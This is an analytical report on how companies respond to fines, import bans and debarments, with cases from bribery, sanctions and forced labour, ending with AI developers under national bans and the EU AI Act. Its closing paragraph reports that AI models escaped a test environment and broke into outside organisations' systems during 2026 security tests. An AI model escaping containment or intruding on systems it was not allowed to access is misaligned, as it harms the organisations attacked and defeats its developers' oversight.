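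Among companies that registered before 2010, 30% of those from convention countries had bribed, compared with 21% of those from other countries. Among companies that registered later, the shares were about 22% and nearly 27%. In statistical models that adjust for differences between the companies, the convention's estimated effect is a reduction of 12 to 28 percentage points, though some versions give no clear result. The fall came mainly from companies whose home governments actively brought cases. The share of British companies that had bribed fell from 45% to 24% after Britain passed a strict new law in 2010. Companies from convention countries with weak enforcement did not bribe less than before.

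This is unusually good evidence because it measures what companies did, and the change appeared where the risk of punishment had risen. But part of the estimated effect comes from increased bribery among companies from countries outside the convention. Jensen and Malesky assume that, without the convention, bribery would have risen in the same way among companies from member countries. If the outside companies bribed more because their rivals had stopped, the estimate overstates the convention's effect.

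In the working paper *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) found signs of this worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019 and used only the 658 that came to light outside the company's home country, so that companies would not look worse just because their own government pursued bribery harder. Where companies under the stricter reviews had few competitors from other countries, their bribery cases fell by about as much as the earlier average. Where competition was most intense, the extra cases among companies not under those reviews were nearly twice the number that the reviews prevented.

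Fewer discovered cases may also mean that companies have become better at hiding bribes. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes*, found evidence that companies in Vietnam bribed through intermediaries. The survey there could not detect such bribes, because it included hiring a law firm among its harmless items. So the convention probably reduced bribery by companies from the enforcing countries, but by less than the surveys and case counts suggest.

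The effect could also fade. By 2013 the United States had brought cases against 143 listed companies, while the OECD's other members together had imposed criminal penalties on only 39 companies and other organisations by 2015. President Trump paused enforcement of the American law in February 2025. That year had the fewest corporate settlements in many years, according to the *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier. The Justice Department still brings cases, but the country's securities regulator announced no bribery settlements in 2025, the firm reported in August 2026. One government's decision can therefore lower c for companies worldwide.

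### How often do they offend again?

American authorities had prosecuted 240 companies for foreign bribery by September 2021, and had prosecuted 13 of them, just over 5%, twice, according to Today's General Counsel's *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (2021). That low rate looks like evidence that punishment works.

But the authorities can count only the repeat offenders they catch. If all 240 companies had gone back to bribing, and each had faced the 6.4% chance of detection that Karpoff and colleagues estimate, about 15 would have been prosecuted again. The actual number was 13, so a low rate of second prosecutions is almost no evidence of reform. The similar numbers don't show that the companies carried on bribing, though, because many had had only a few years to reoffend and investigators probably watch known offenders more closely.

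Repeat offending looks more common in corporate crime as a whole. Lisa Monaco, then the Justice Department's second-ranking official, said in a 2022 speech (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*) that 10% to 20% of large corporate criminal settlements involved repeat offenders. *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, from the campaign group Public Citizen, puts the share at 15%. These are shares of settlements and the 5% is a share of companies, so they aren't directly comparable. Large firms with many subsidiaries also have more chances to break the law.

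### BNP Paribas

In June 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions by moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It agreed to pay $8.97 billion, the largest fine of its kind ever imposed on a bank. That was about €6.6 billion, or 16 months of profit at the 2013 rate of €4.8 billion a year.

A bank usually keeps only a small fraction of each payment it handles. If BNP Paribas made $200 million from this business, which is only a guess, a 3% chance of such a penalty should have been enough to deter it. But the bank could hardly have expected a penalty of this size when the payments began. In 2005 American regulators fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO about $80 million over failures that included payments for Iran and Libya. A firm is deterred by the fine it expects at the time, so a huge fine years later can only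 influence its next decision.

BNP Paribas could afford the financial penalty. It still made a small profit in 2014, kept its dividend unchanged and earned €6.7 billion in 2015. Even so, it set up a department in New York to oversee the group's compliance with American sanctions and agreed to route all its dollar payments through its New York branch, where American regulators could inspect them. Thirteen employees, including one of the bank's most senior executives, left at the insistence of New York's banking regulator, although prosecutors charged no individual.

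The money and the New York regulator's power to revoke the bank's licence probably both contributed to these changes. An international bank that can't handle dollars loses far more than 16 months of profit. The regulator instead barred the parts of the bank that were most involved from clearing dollar payments through New York for a year, which showed it was willing to use this power.

### Banks abandon lawful customers

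Fear of such penalties also leads banks to drop lawful customers, as can happen in grey-listed countries. Suppose a money-transfer company in a poor country brings a bank $50,000 a year in profit, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the bank to a $1 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000, so the bank is better off closing the account, even though the customer is almost certainly honest.

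Somalia has almost no banks with foreign connections, and many families live on money from relatives abroad. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most of the transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the companies that sent them. Worldwide, the number of banks actively handling payments for foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Banks withdrew partly because they feared penalties, but also because low profits and the cost of checking customers made small markets unattractive.

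Companies respond to anti-bribery law in a similar way. Crippa studied investments that 3,871 firms made between 2006 and 2011. Firms under anti-bribery laws were 27% more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries, but 52% less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. Leaving a country stops a firm from bribing there, but it takes away lawful investment and may leave the market to less scrupulous competitors.

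### Apple and Meta under European law

The European Union fines technology companies for breaking regional laws, not commitments between states, but the fines still show how some of the world's most profitable firms respond to financial penalties.

| Company and law | Fine | Share of annual profit | Days of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, data protection (2023) | €1.2 billion | 3.3% | 12 |
| Apple, Digital Markets Act (2025) | €500 million | 0.6% | 2 |
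| Meta, Digital Markets Act (2025) | €200 million | 0.4% | 1 |

(The shares use Meta's profit for 2023 and 2024 and Apple's for its 2024 financial year.)

Ireland's data regulator fined Meta in May 2023 for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. It also ordered Meta to stop the transfers within about five months. The order was the bigger threat, since Meta had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. Meta appealed. In July, before the deadline, the EU approved a new arrangement with the United States that gave Europeans more protection against American surveillance. Meta used it to continue the transfers with little change to its own conduct.

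In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. In June, as the deadline for complying ran out, Apple let developers in the EU promote and link to such offers. It also introduced new fees on the resulting sales, which protected much of the income that the old rule had brought in. Apple then challenged the fine in court.

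The Commission fined Meta for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting the company combine their personal data for advertising. Meta also went to court, but in December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer EU users a third choice, free use with less personalised advertising, from January 2026.

The fines, equal to two days' profit for Apple and one day's for Meta, are unlikely to have changed either firm's behaviour. But both also faced further penalties of up to 5% of their average worldwide daily revenue for each day they failed to comply. For Apple, that would have been up to about $54 million a day, or nearly $20 billion a year, roughly a fifth of its profit. Apple therefore had good reason to make some change before the deadline and argue about the rest afterwards.

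Even a recurring penalty has to be large to change a firm's behaviour. In 2022 the Dutch competition authority charged Apple €5 million a week for not letting dating apps use other payment systems. That was about 0.3% of what Apple earned in a week, and Apple paid it for ten weeks, until the total reached the €50 million limit. Apple offered acceptable terms only after the authority began talking about a new order with higher penalties.

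### When a fine is more than a price

A firm can treat a fine as a business expense if it can pay once and keep the profit from the breach. Penalties that grow with each offence can prevent this. The Digital Markets Act, for example, doubles the maximum fine from 10% of worldwide revenue to 20% for a company that repeats a similar offence. Authorities don't always use such powers. LexBlog reported that ABB, a Swiss engineering company, was the first to settle three separate American foreign-bribery cases. Volkov, a lawyer and podcaster, notes that the Justice Department praised ABB's cooperation in the third case, which ABB paid $315 million to settle. In 2025 the department ended its agreement with ABB early.

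The fines can also be lower than the law suggests. *DPA Discounts* (Haugh and McCartney, 2024) examined more than ten years of American agreements in foreign-bribery cases and found that companies consistently paid a discounted penalty. Under the most common kind, a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors drop the charges if the company pays and carries out promised reforms. The working paper *Crime and Punishment* found that, compared with companies that pleaded guilty, companies with these agreements later committed fewer crimes that the Justice Department punished but broke more regulations. Prosecutors may offer the agreements to companies that were more likely to reform anyway, so this doesn't settle whether leniency works.

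Personal liability should be harder for a company to absorb, because it can pay a manager's fine but can't serve his prison sentence. In the 143 bribery cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, only 31 people went to prison, for an average of 15 months. A manager who expected a bonus for winning a contract could reasonably ignore that risk. Monaco wanted companies to recover pay from those responsible, so that innocent shareholders would bear less of the cost. Nobody has yet shown how much this changes managers' decisions.

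An outside monitor who checks payments and records from inside the company makes the next offence more likely to be caught. This benefit lasts only while the monitor is there, and the US Justice Department ended the monitoring of Glencore, a commodities trader, early in 2025.

The threat of a penalty worse than a fine is probably the strongest of these incentives, but governments hesitate to carry it out against a large employer. In 2002, American prosecutors won a conviction against the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm collapsed, its employees had to find other jobs, and in 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A company that employs tens of thousands of people can now reasonably doubt that prosecutors would destroy it. It has more reason to fear a limited ban like the one on BNP Paribas, which hurt the part of the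 bank responsible and let the rest keep operating.

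## Do firms change when they lose a market, a supplier or public contracts?

New York's partial ban on BNP Paribas had a fixed end date. Many other exclusions last until a government or lender is satisfied with the firm's conduct, which gives the firm a continuing reason to change. Some firms have made real reforms to regain a market or a supplier, mainly when they knew what to change and could afford it. Others found new suppliers or customers, and some closed.

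### Why exclusion differs from a fine

Suppose a country bans the goods of a manufacturer that was earning $10 million a month there. The manufacturer can make up half of that by selling elsewhere, so the ban costs it $5 million a month. Reforming its factories would cost $40 million upfront and $1 million a month afterwards. If reform ends the ban, the manufacturer gains a net $4 million a month and recovers the upfront cost in ten months.

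A single fine of $50 million costs the manufacturer as much as ten months of the ban, but the manufacturer owes the fine whether or not it reforms. If it could replace 90% of its lost earnings, though, the ban would cost only $1 million a month, no more than the running cost of reform.

Losing a supplier can do far more damage than the value of the purchases suggests, because a company without a $5 chip may be unable to make a $300 phone. Exclusion also shifts the burden of proof to the firm, whereas a firm that has paid a fine can carry on until the authorities catch it again. When the United States bans goods over forced labour, the importer has to provide "satisfactory evidence" that the goods were made without it, as Covington's *Breaking Developments in Business and Human Rights Enforcement* (2021) explains.

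### ZTE loses its American suppliers

The United States fined ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, and cut it off from American suppliers a year later. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to a penalty of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea. Its executives had devised a scheme to evade American rules and had obstructed the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty*. ZTE paid $892 million of the penalty. The settlement included a suspended order that would cut ZTE off from American suppliers if it broke the terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order* (2018).

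ZTE told the American government that it was disciplining the employees involved, but it gave them bonuses instead. On 15 April 2018 the Commerce Department activated the order, which covered even off-the-shelf parts and commercial software (*ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018)). ZTE had no ready replacement for many American chips. In early May it announced that its main operations had stopped, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

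ZTE accepted new terms in June. It paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in an account that it would forfeit if it broke the agreement. Together, these sums were about twice its profit for 2017. ZTE also had to replace its board and senior executives within 30 days (Associated Press' *Commerce Secretary*). For ten years, it had to accept compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the order in July, shortly after ZTE deposited the $400 million (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018)).

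The ban achieved more than the earlier fine, after which ZTE still did not punish the people responsible. But politics helped to end the ban. In May, before the new settlement, President Trump announced that he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business, and complained of "too many jobs in China lost". ZTE's change of managers also does not prove that its exports were lawful afterwards.

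### Huawei finds other suppliers

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, ZTE's much larger rival, on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. At first the department allowed some sales under temporary licences. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and Huawei lost its main source of advanced phone chips.

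Huawei's consumer business, mostly phones, halved from 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021. Part of that fall came from the sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, but Huawei had sold Honor because of the restrictions. The company's annual reports show how its total revenue fell and recovered:

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 59.3 |
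| 2019 | 858.8 | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 68.0 |

(Gains from selling businesses, including Honor, raised the profits for 2021 and 2023.)

Fortune (2025) described Huawei as thriving after it had "adapted" to the sanctions. *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the company's 2025 revenue was its second-highest on record. But if revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, Huawei would have taken in about 730 billion yuan more from 2021 to 2025, nearly ten months of its 2020 revenue. Revenue had grown by 19% in 2019, so without the restrictions it would probably have risen above the 2020 level.

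Finding substitutes was expensive too. Huawei (2026) reported spending 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8% of revenue, compared with about 14% in 2018. At the 2018 share, it would have spent roughly 68 billion yuan less, an amount equal to its profit for the year. Some of the extra money went into new businesses such as cars, so the restrictions don't account for all of it.

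Huawei also had to replace Google's version of Android. By the end of 2025, more than 36 million devices ran the two latest versions of its own system, HarmonyOS, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026). Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 alone, but the 36 million excludes the many Huawei devices that still run older versions of HarmonyOS.

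### Why the two firms responded differently

Three differences could explain why ZTE gave in and Huawei did not:

| | ZTE | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing supplies | Almost no time and few substitutes | Own chip designs, stockpiles and over a year before the tightest restrictions |
| Help from the Chinese state | Mainly diplomacy | A protected home market and money for chip-making |
| Way back | A settlement with definite terms | No clear set of steps |

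Huawei's size helped it find substitutes. Its revenue in 2018 was more than six times ZTE's in 2017, so it could spend far more on research and survive several bad years.

State backing did not by itself lead to defiance. ZTE is partly state-owned, while Huawei is formally owned by its employees. China's leaders got ZTE a settlement because no subsidy could have produced the missing chips within weeks. Huawei had enough time for money to help. A consortium that included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen bought Honor from Huawei, and the US semiconductor industry's trade association claimed in 2023 that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state support for chip factories. That figure may be unreliable because the association represents Huawei's competitors.

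Huawei also had much less reason to expect relief. American prosecutors had accused it of misleading banks about its business in Iran, but the United States also saw its equipment as a security risk because of the company's ties to China. No fine or change of management could remove that suspicion. The government can take companies off the Entity List only if the officials in charge agree unanimously. In the compliance condition, p was high for ZTE and close to zero for Huawei.

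We can't tell from two firms which difference mattered most. Access to substitutes probably determined whether each firm could survive the exclusion, and the offer of a settlement determined whether it could end the exclusion by complying. ZTE might well have collapsed rather than reformed if the United States had not offered it a settlement. In 2019, Huawei might have accepted a deal like ZTE's, but it was never offered one.

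### Top Glove repays its workers

Top Glove, a Malaysian company, is the world's largest maker of rubber gloves. Many of its workers came from countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal and had paid recruitment agents large fees, often with borrowed money. These debts made it hard to leave. On 15 July 2020 American customs ordered ports to hold back the company's gloves, and in March 2021 it replaced the order with a formal finding of forced labour.

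Top Glove began repaying the fees in August 2020. Customs lifted the ban on 10 September 2021. By then the company had paid workers more than $30 million and improved their housing and working conditions, according to a customs statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Top Glove's law firm called the reversal the first of its kind in 27 years (Benjamin L. England & Associates' *CBP Modifies Top Glove Finding* (2021)).

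This is strong evidence of compliance because money reached the people the company had wronged. It doesn't show that recruitment agents have stopped charging new workers, which is harder to check from a factory in Malaysia.

Reform was also unusually cheap for Top Glove. The pandemic had pushed its profit to nearly $2 billion in the year to August 2021, so the repayments cost less than 2% of that year's profit. Global demand for gloves was high, so Top Glove could have sold many of them elsewhere. The low cost of reform therefore probably mattered as much as the loss of American buyers. A company with thin margins might have looked for less demanding customers.

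### The ban on goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, bans American imports of goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of China, unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence that they don't involve forced labour. It also covers goods from companies elsewhere in China that the American government has listed for using forced labour from Xinjiang or buying from the region.

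*Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, by the American research institute CSIS, reports that by August 2025 American customs had detained 16,755 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion under the Act, and that the Act's list included 144 companies. Importers in several industries changed their purchases. After customs began detaining vinyl flooring in March 2023, American imports of it fell by 48% from a year earlier. A German carmaker told customs that its cars contained a part from a newly listed supplier, and replaced the part while the cars waited in port. Researchers had linked the two companies the year before, but the carmaker acted only after the listing.

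The BBC tested tomato paste sold as Italian in several countries. It found Chinese tomatoes in some of the British and European samples but none in the American ones. Because the shops sold similar products under different laws, the comparison suggests that the American ban kept these tomatoes out of American shops and that the growers still had buyers in Europe.

Solar manufacturers have set up separate production lines for the United States, which can let them obey its ban on imports from Xinjiang without producing less there. For example, if a company makes 100 tonnes of silicon, 30 of them in Xinjiang, and sells 20 tonnes to American buyers, it can fill the American orders from the 70 tonnes made elsewhere and keep making 30 tonnes in Xinjiang for other customers. Import bans would force it to cut production in Xinjiang only if buyers covered by the bans wanted more than 70 tonnes in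 total.

Xinjiang's capacity to make solar-grade silicon increased between 2021 and 2025, even though its share of world capacity fell from about 41% to 24.8%. The share fell because world capacity grew faster, by more than about 65%, so the fall is not in itself evidence of reform. Xinjiang's share of China's production of the less refined silicon used to make solar-grade silicon has risen to 53%. Hoshine, a silicon producer whose goods the United States blocked in 2021, more than doubled its sales by 2024, to over 1.2 million tonnes, and about 90% still came from Xinjiang. These sales figures come from *China's Solar Industry Redesigned Itself Around U.S. Forced Labor Law*, a report by the campaign group Victims of Communism.

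In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45% of companies that had a shipment stopped under the law said they had re-exported it to another country. Some Chinese companies sold or closed their Xinjiang factories, but CSIS notes that some of these factories kept operating under other owners or names, sometimes supplying the company that had sold them.

Other suppliers lost business they could not replace. A state-owned maker of PVC, the plastic in vinyl flooring, reported that its operating income fell 18%, 28% and 19% in three successive years, a combined fall of more than half. The Chinese state protected some of its own companies. A study that CSIS describes found that firms controlled by a paramilitary conglomerate in Xinjiang lost about $129 million in market value after American sanctions. The conglomerate then received cheaper loans, lower taxes and higher subsidies.

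A few companies have said they refuse workers from China's state labour transfer programmes, which pressure Uyghurs and other minorities into jobs, but there is little sign that the programmes have shrunk. Chinese government reports suggest there were more than 3 million transfers in 2023, and Victims of Communism puts the 2025 total, the highest on record, above 3 million too. Both figures count transfers, so a person who moved twice may be counted twice.

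CSIS argues that the law has still had an enormous impact, since no one could expect an import ban to end forced labour within three years. That is a fair assessment of how the law changed what American companies buy, but it overstates the law's effect on suppliers, because much of the production has continued for other customers.

Top Glove could repay its workers and ask inspectors to confirm the payments. To reform, a factory in Xinjiang would have to refuse a government programme. Even if it did, it may be unable to prove it, because outsiders can't interview its workers freely.

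The effect on American imports may also be fading. Customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* describes a gap between the cotton origins that importers report and those that Oritain's tests found. Turkistan Times' *China Uses Digital Trade Network to Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* reports that exposure to banned cotton has returned to its level before the restrictions. Oritain sells origin tests, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but one would expect importers to return to cheaper cotton once customs becomes unlikely to detain their shipments.

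### The World Bank's conditions for release

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and hospitals. It bars firms that commit fraud or corruption when bidding for or carrying out the work. Its usual penalty, debarment with conditional release, has a minimum term and does not end automatically. All 28 firms and individuals that it debarred through its own cases in the year to June 2025 received this penalty, with minimum terms from 15 months to almost five and a half years (World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion*).

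To get off the list, a firm must deal with the original misconduct and put an effective compliance programme into practice. Miller (2025), in *World Bank Group Integrity Compliance Office*, says her office looks for evidence such as records of business partners the firm has turned away, expense claims it has refused and investigations it has carried out. A firm that has not used its programme would find these records harder to produce than a written code of conduct.

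The World Bank keeps firms debarred if they don't meet its conditions for release. It debarred Sego Ventures, a Nigerian company, in June 2011 for at least two years, but lists the ban as continuing because the company has not met the conditions. A state-owned highway company in East Asia and the Pacific regained its eligibility in June 2025, after more than a decade and a complete overhaul of its compliance system, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026).

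Mayer Brown also reports that 39% of those sanctioned by the World Bank's appeal board since it began have won release. Some of the other 61% are still serving their minimum terms, and others may have closed or stopped seeking the Bank's contracts, so we can't assume that they all refused to reform. Release also doesn't prove that a firm stays honest. No good study appears to follow released firms and compare their later bids with those of similar firms that were never debarred.

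The best data on what debarment does to firms come from Brazil. *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement* (Szerman 2022) compares changes at establishments that Brazilian authorities debarred between 2014 and 2016 with changes at matched establishments that had not been debarred. The debarred establishments lost 47.7% of their employees on average and were 15.1 percentage points more likely to disappear from official employment records. The damage was greater for establishments that depended more on government work.

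Szerman measured the economic damage from debarment but did not measure firms' honesty. Workers' earnings were about 22% lower on average, mostly because some lost their jobs. She also warns that debarment may lead owners to change a company's ownership or tax number. Some establishments that seem to have closed may therefore have reopened under another name, so her estimate of closures could be too high.

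### Affiliates and other lenders

A corporate group can keep bidding for contracts through subsidiaries that are not debarred. In 2017 the World Bank debarred five subsidiaries of SMEC, an Australian engineering firm, but other parts of the group remained eligible (Devex's *How can your organization get re-listed after being debarred?*). Those other parts may have done nothing wrong, so this isn't necessarily evasion. To catch evasion, the Bank can extend a ban to a company that takes over a debarred firm's business. Public registers of company owners help with this (U4's *Publicly available debarment lists suitable for ODA funded contracting*).

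The Bank used this power against China Communications Construction Company. In 2009 it had debarred another Chinese company, China Road and Bridge, over a roads project in the Philippines. Two years later it extended the ban to China Communications, which had taken over that company's business. The ban lasted until January 2017.

When the World Bank barred China Road and Bridge from its projects, the company could replace them with contracts funded by Chinese lenders. Since 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks have enforced most of each other's debarments, but China's state banks don't take part. The company began building Kenya's railway from Mombasa to Nairobi in 2014, mostly with Chinese loans, while the World Bank's ban was still in force.

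David-Barrett and Fazekas (2022), who study World Bank-funded procurement, warn that corrupt firms and officials may move to areas with weaker controls. A country's World Bank projects could then become less corrupt while its total corruption stays the same.

### Four responses to exclusion

| Response | Example | When it is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Top Glove | The firm can make and prove the change, reform costs less than exclusion, and it expects to regain access |
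| Substitution of suppliers | Huawei | The firm has time and money to replace what it has lost, and little prospect of relief |
| Diversion to other buyers | Hoshine | Enough customers remain who don't enforce the ban |
| Exit | Some Brazilian contractors | The firm depends on one customer and can't survive until it regains access |

These conditions come from a few well-known cases, and only the Brazilian study has a comparison group. The conditions also overlap. A solar company can comply on the production line that serves American buyers and sell its other goods elsewhere. A contractor that formally closes may return under a new name.

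The government or lender that imposes the exclusion can influence some of these conditions by offering the firm a clear way to regain access, as the Commerce Department did for ZTE, and by getting other buyers to enforce the same ban, as the development banks do. The length of a ban is harder to get right. A large group can wait out a short ban, while a small contractor that loses half its staff in the first year may close before the World Bank's minimum term ends. A shorter minimum with the same conditions could make the contractor more likely to reform.

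## How have AI developers responded to fines, bans and lost access?

A small contractor may not survive a long ban, but the companies that build advanced AI can mostly survive losing one country or customer. Still, when a government has blocked their service and demanded something minor, such as a privacy notice, they have usually complied within weeks. There is much less evidence about how they respond to larger demands. By early December 2026, the EU had fined no one under its rules for general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, an American frontier developer (a firm that trains some of the most capable AI models), refused a demand from the Pentagon, but the contracts it lost were a tiny part of its business. American limits on chip sales have hurt Chinese developers far more, but the US government has never told them what they could do to end the limits.

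### Countries that blocked a chatbot

| Service and country | Blocked | Restored | Days | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 | Privacy notices, a way to object, age confirmation |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | No settlement with the privacy regulator that year | – | None agreed with that regulator |
| DeepSeek, South Korea (new downloads only) | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 72 | Fewer data transfers, a way to opt out of training |
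| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 22 | Limits on editing images of real people |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 | The same limits |

Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT because OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI published an explanation, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It did not have to retrain the model. The regulator let OpenAI delete data about a person when it could not correct a false statement about them.

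OpenAI earned very little in Italy at the time. When the regulator fined it €15 million in December 2024 for the original breaches, OpenAI challenged the fine in court and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Lost Italian sales therefore can't have been its main worry. Other European regulators had begun asking similar questions, and OpenAI probably complied to stop them from copying the ban.

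DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded differently to regulators in Italy and South Korea within a month. It told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In South Korea it admitted that it had paid too little attention to local law, appointed a representative and accepted a pause in downloads. It then stopped sending users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Korean regulator had left existing users connected and named specific faults, which made cooperation easier. Even in Italy, DeepSeek later agreed with the competition authority to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false, a less demanding change than accepting European privacy law.

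Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children. X, the social network that offers Grok, restricted the editing of pictures of real people, and both governments restored access after receiving assurances. We can't attribute the whole change to the bans, because British, European and Californian authorities were also putting pressure on X at the time. The change was also incomplete, since Reuters reporters could still get Grok to make sexualised images of people in early February, even when they told it that those people had not consented.

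The EU has since banned AI systems that make such images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### How large an EU fine can be

The EU's AI Act also covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that could cause widespread harm must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

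The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The year used to calculate a fine makes a big difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue in 2025 was $4,585 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, so a fine decided in 2026 could be at most about $138 million. Anthropic spent $8,945 million on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or roughly $49 million a day, so the largest possible fine would have covered less than three days of that spending.

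A fine is more likely to come in 2027 or later, when the ceiling will depend on 2026 revenue. That was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and, according to figures for investors that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* quotes, another $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Three percent of those nine months' revenue is already $1 billion, or about 20 days of computing at the earlier rate. (Multiplying the third quarter by four would give an annualised $67 billion and a ceiling of $2 billion, but the company has not booked that much revenue in any financial year.)

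A developer might not hold back a model even to avoid a $1 billion fine. Suppose the EU required a safety test that would delay a new model by two months, and the model would add 10% to Anthropic's sales. At its third-quarter sales rate, the company would forgo about $1.1 billion in sales. It would lose less than that in profit, and some customers would wait, but it might also expect to escape the fine. If it put the chance of a $1 billion fine at one in four, the expected cost would be $250 million.

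A ban from the European market would be a stronger threat. If European customers brought in a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which is only a guess, a ban would cost the company nearly $1.7 billion in sales every quarter until the Commission lifted it.

### Who signed the code of practice

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a plan for finding and reducing serious risks and to give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it. They must also give independent evaluators access to their models and keep a model off the market if its risks are unacceptable.

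OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Refusing to sign does not breach the Act, because developers may show that they comply in other ways.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code a year before the Commission could fine them. The prospect of enforcement probably helped, since signing made it easier to satisfy the AI Office later. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published safety plans, so the code required fairly little that was new. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties, where high compliance may only mean that the commitments are shallow.

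Some companies have delayed products in Europe or kept them out:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, about two months after most other countries.
- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU in February 2025, nearly three months after the United States.
- Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until the spring of 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act.
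- Meta withheld the versions of its Llama models that can process images, and its 2025 licence still excluded companies based in the EU.

All of these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and privacy and competition law explain most of them. They show that developers will go a few months without European customers while they deal with a legal problem. Only Meta stayed out longer, and it lost little revenue because it gave Llama away free.

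### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026 (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers can be fined for that alone.

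Incidents during tests that summer are a harder case for the Commission. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies had signed the code of practice, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes, so signing did not prevent the kind of failure the code is meant to prevent.

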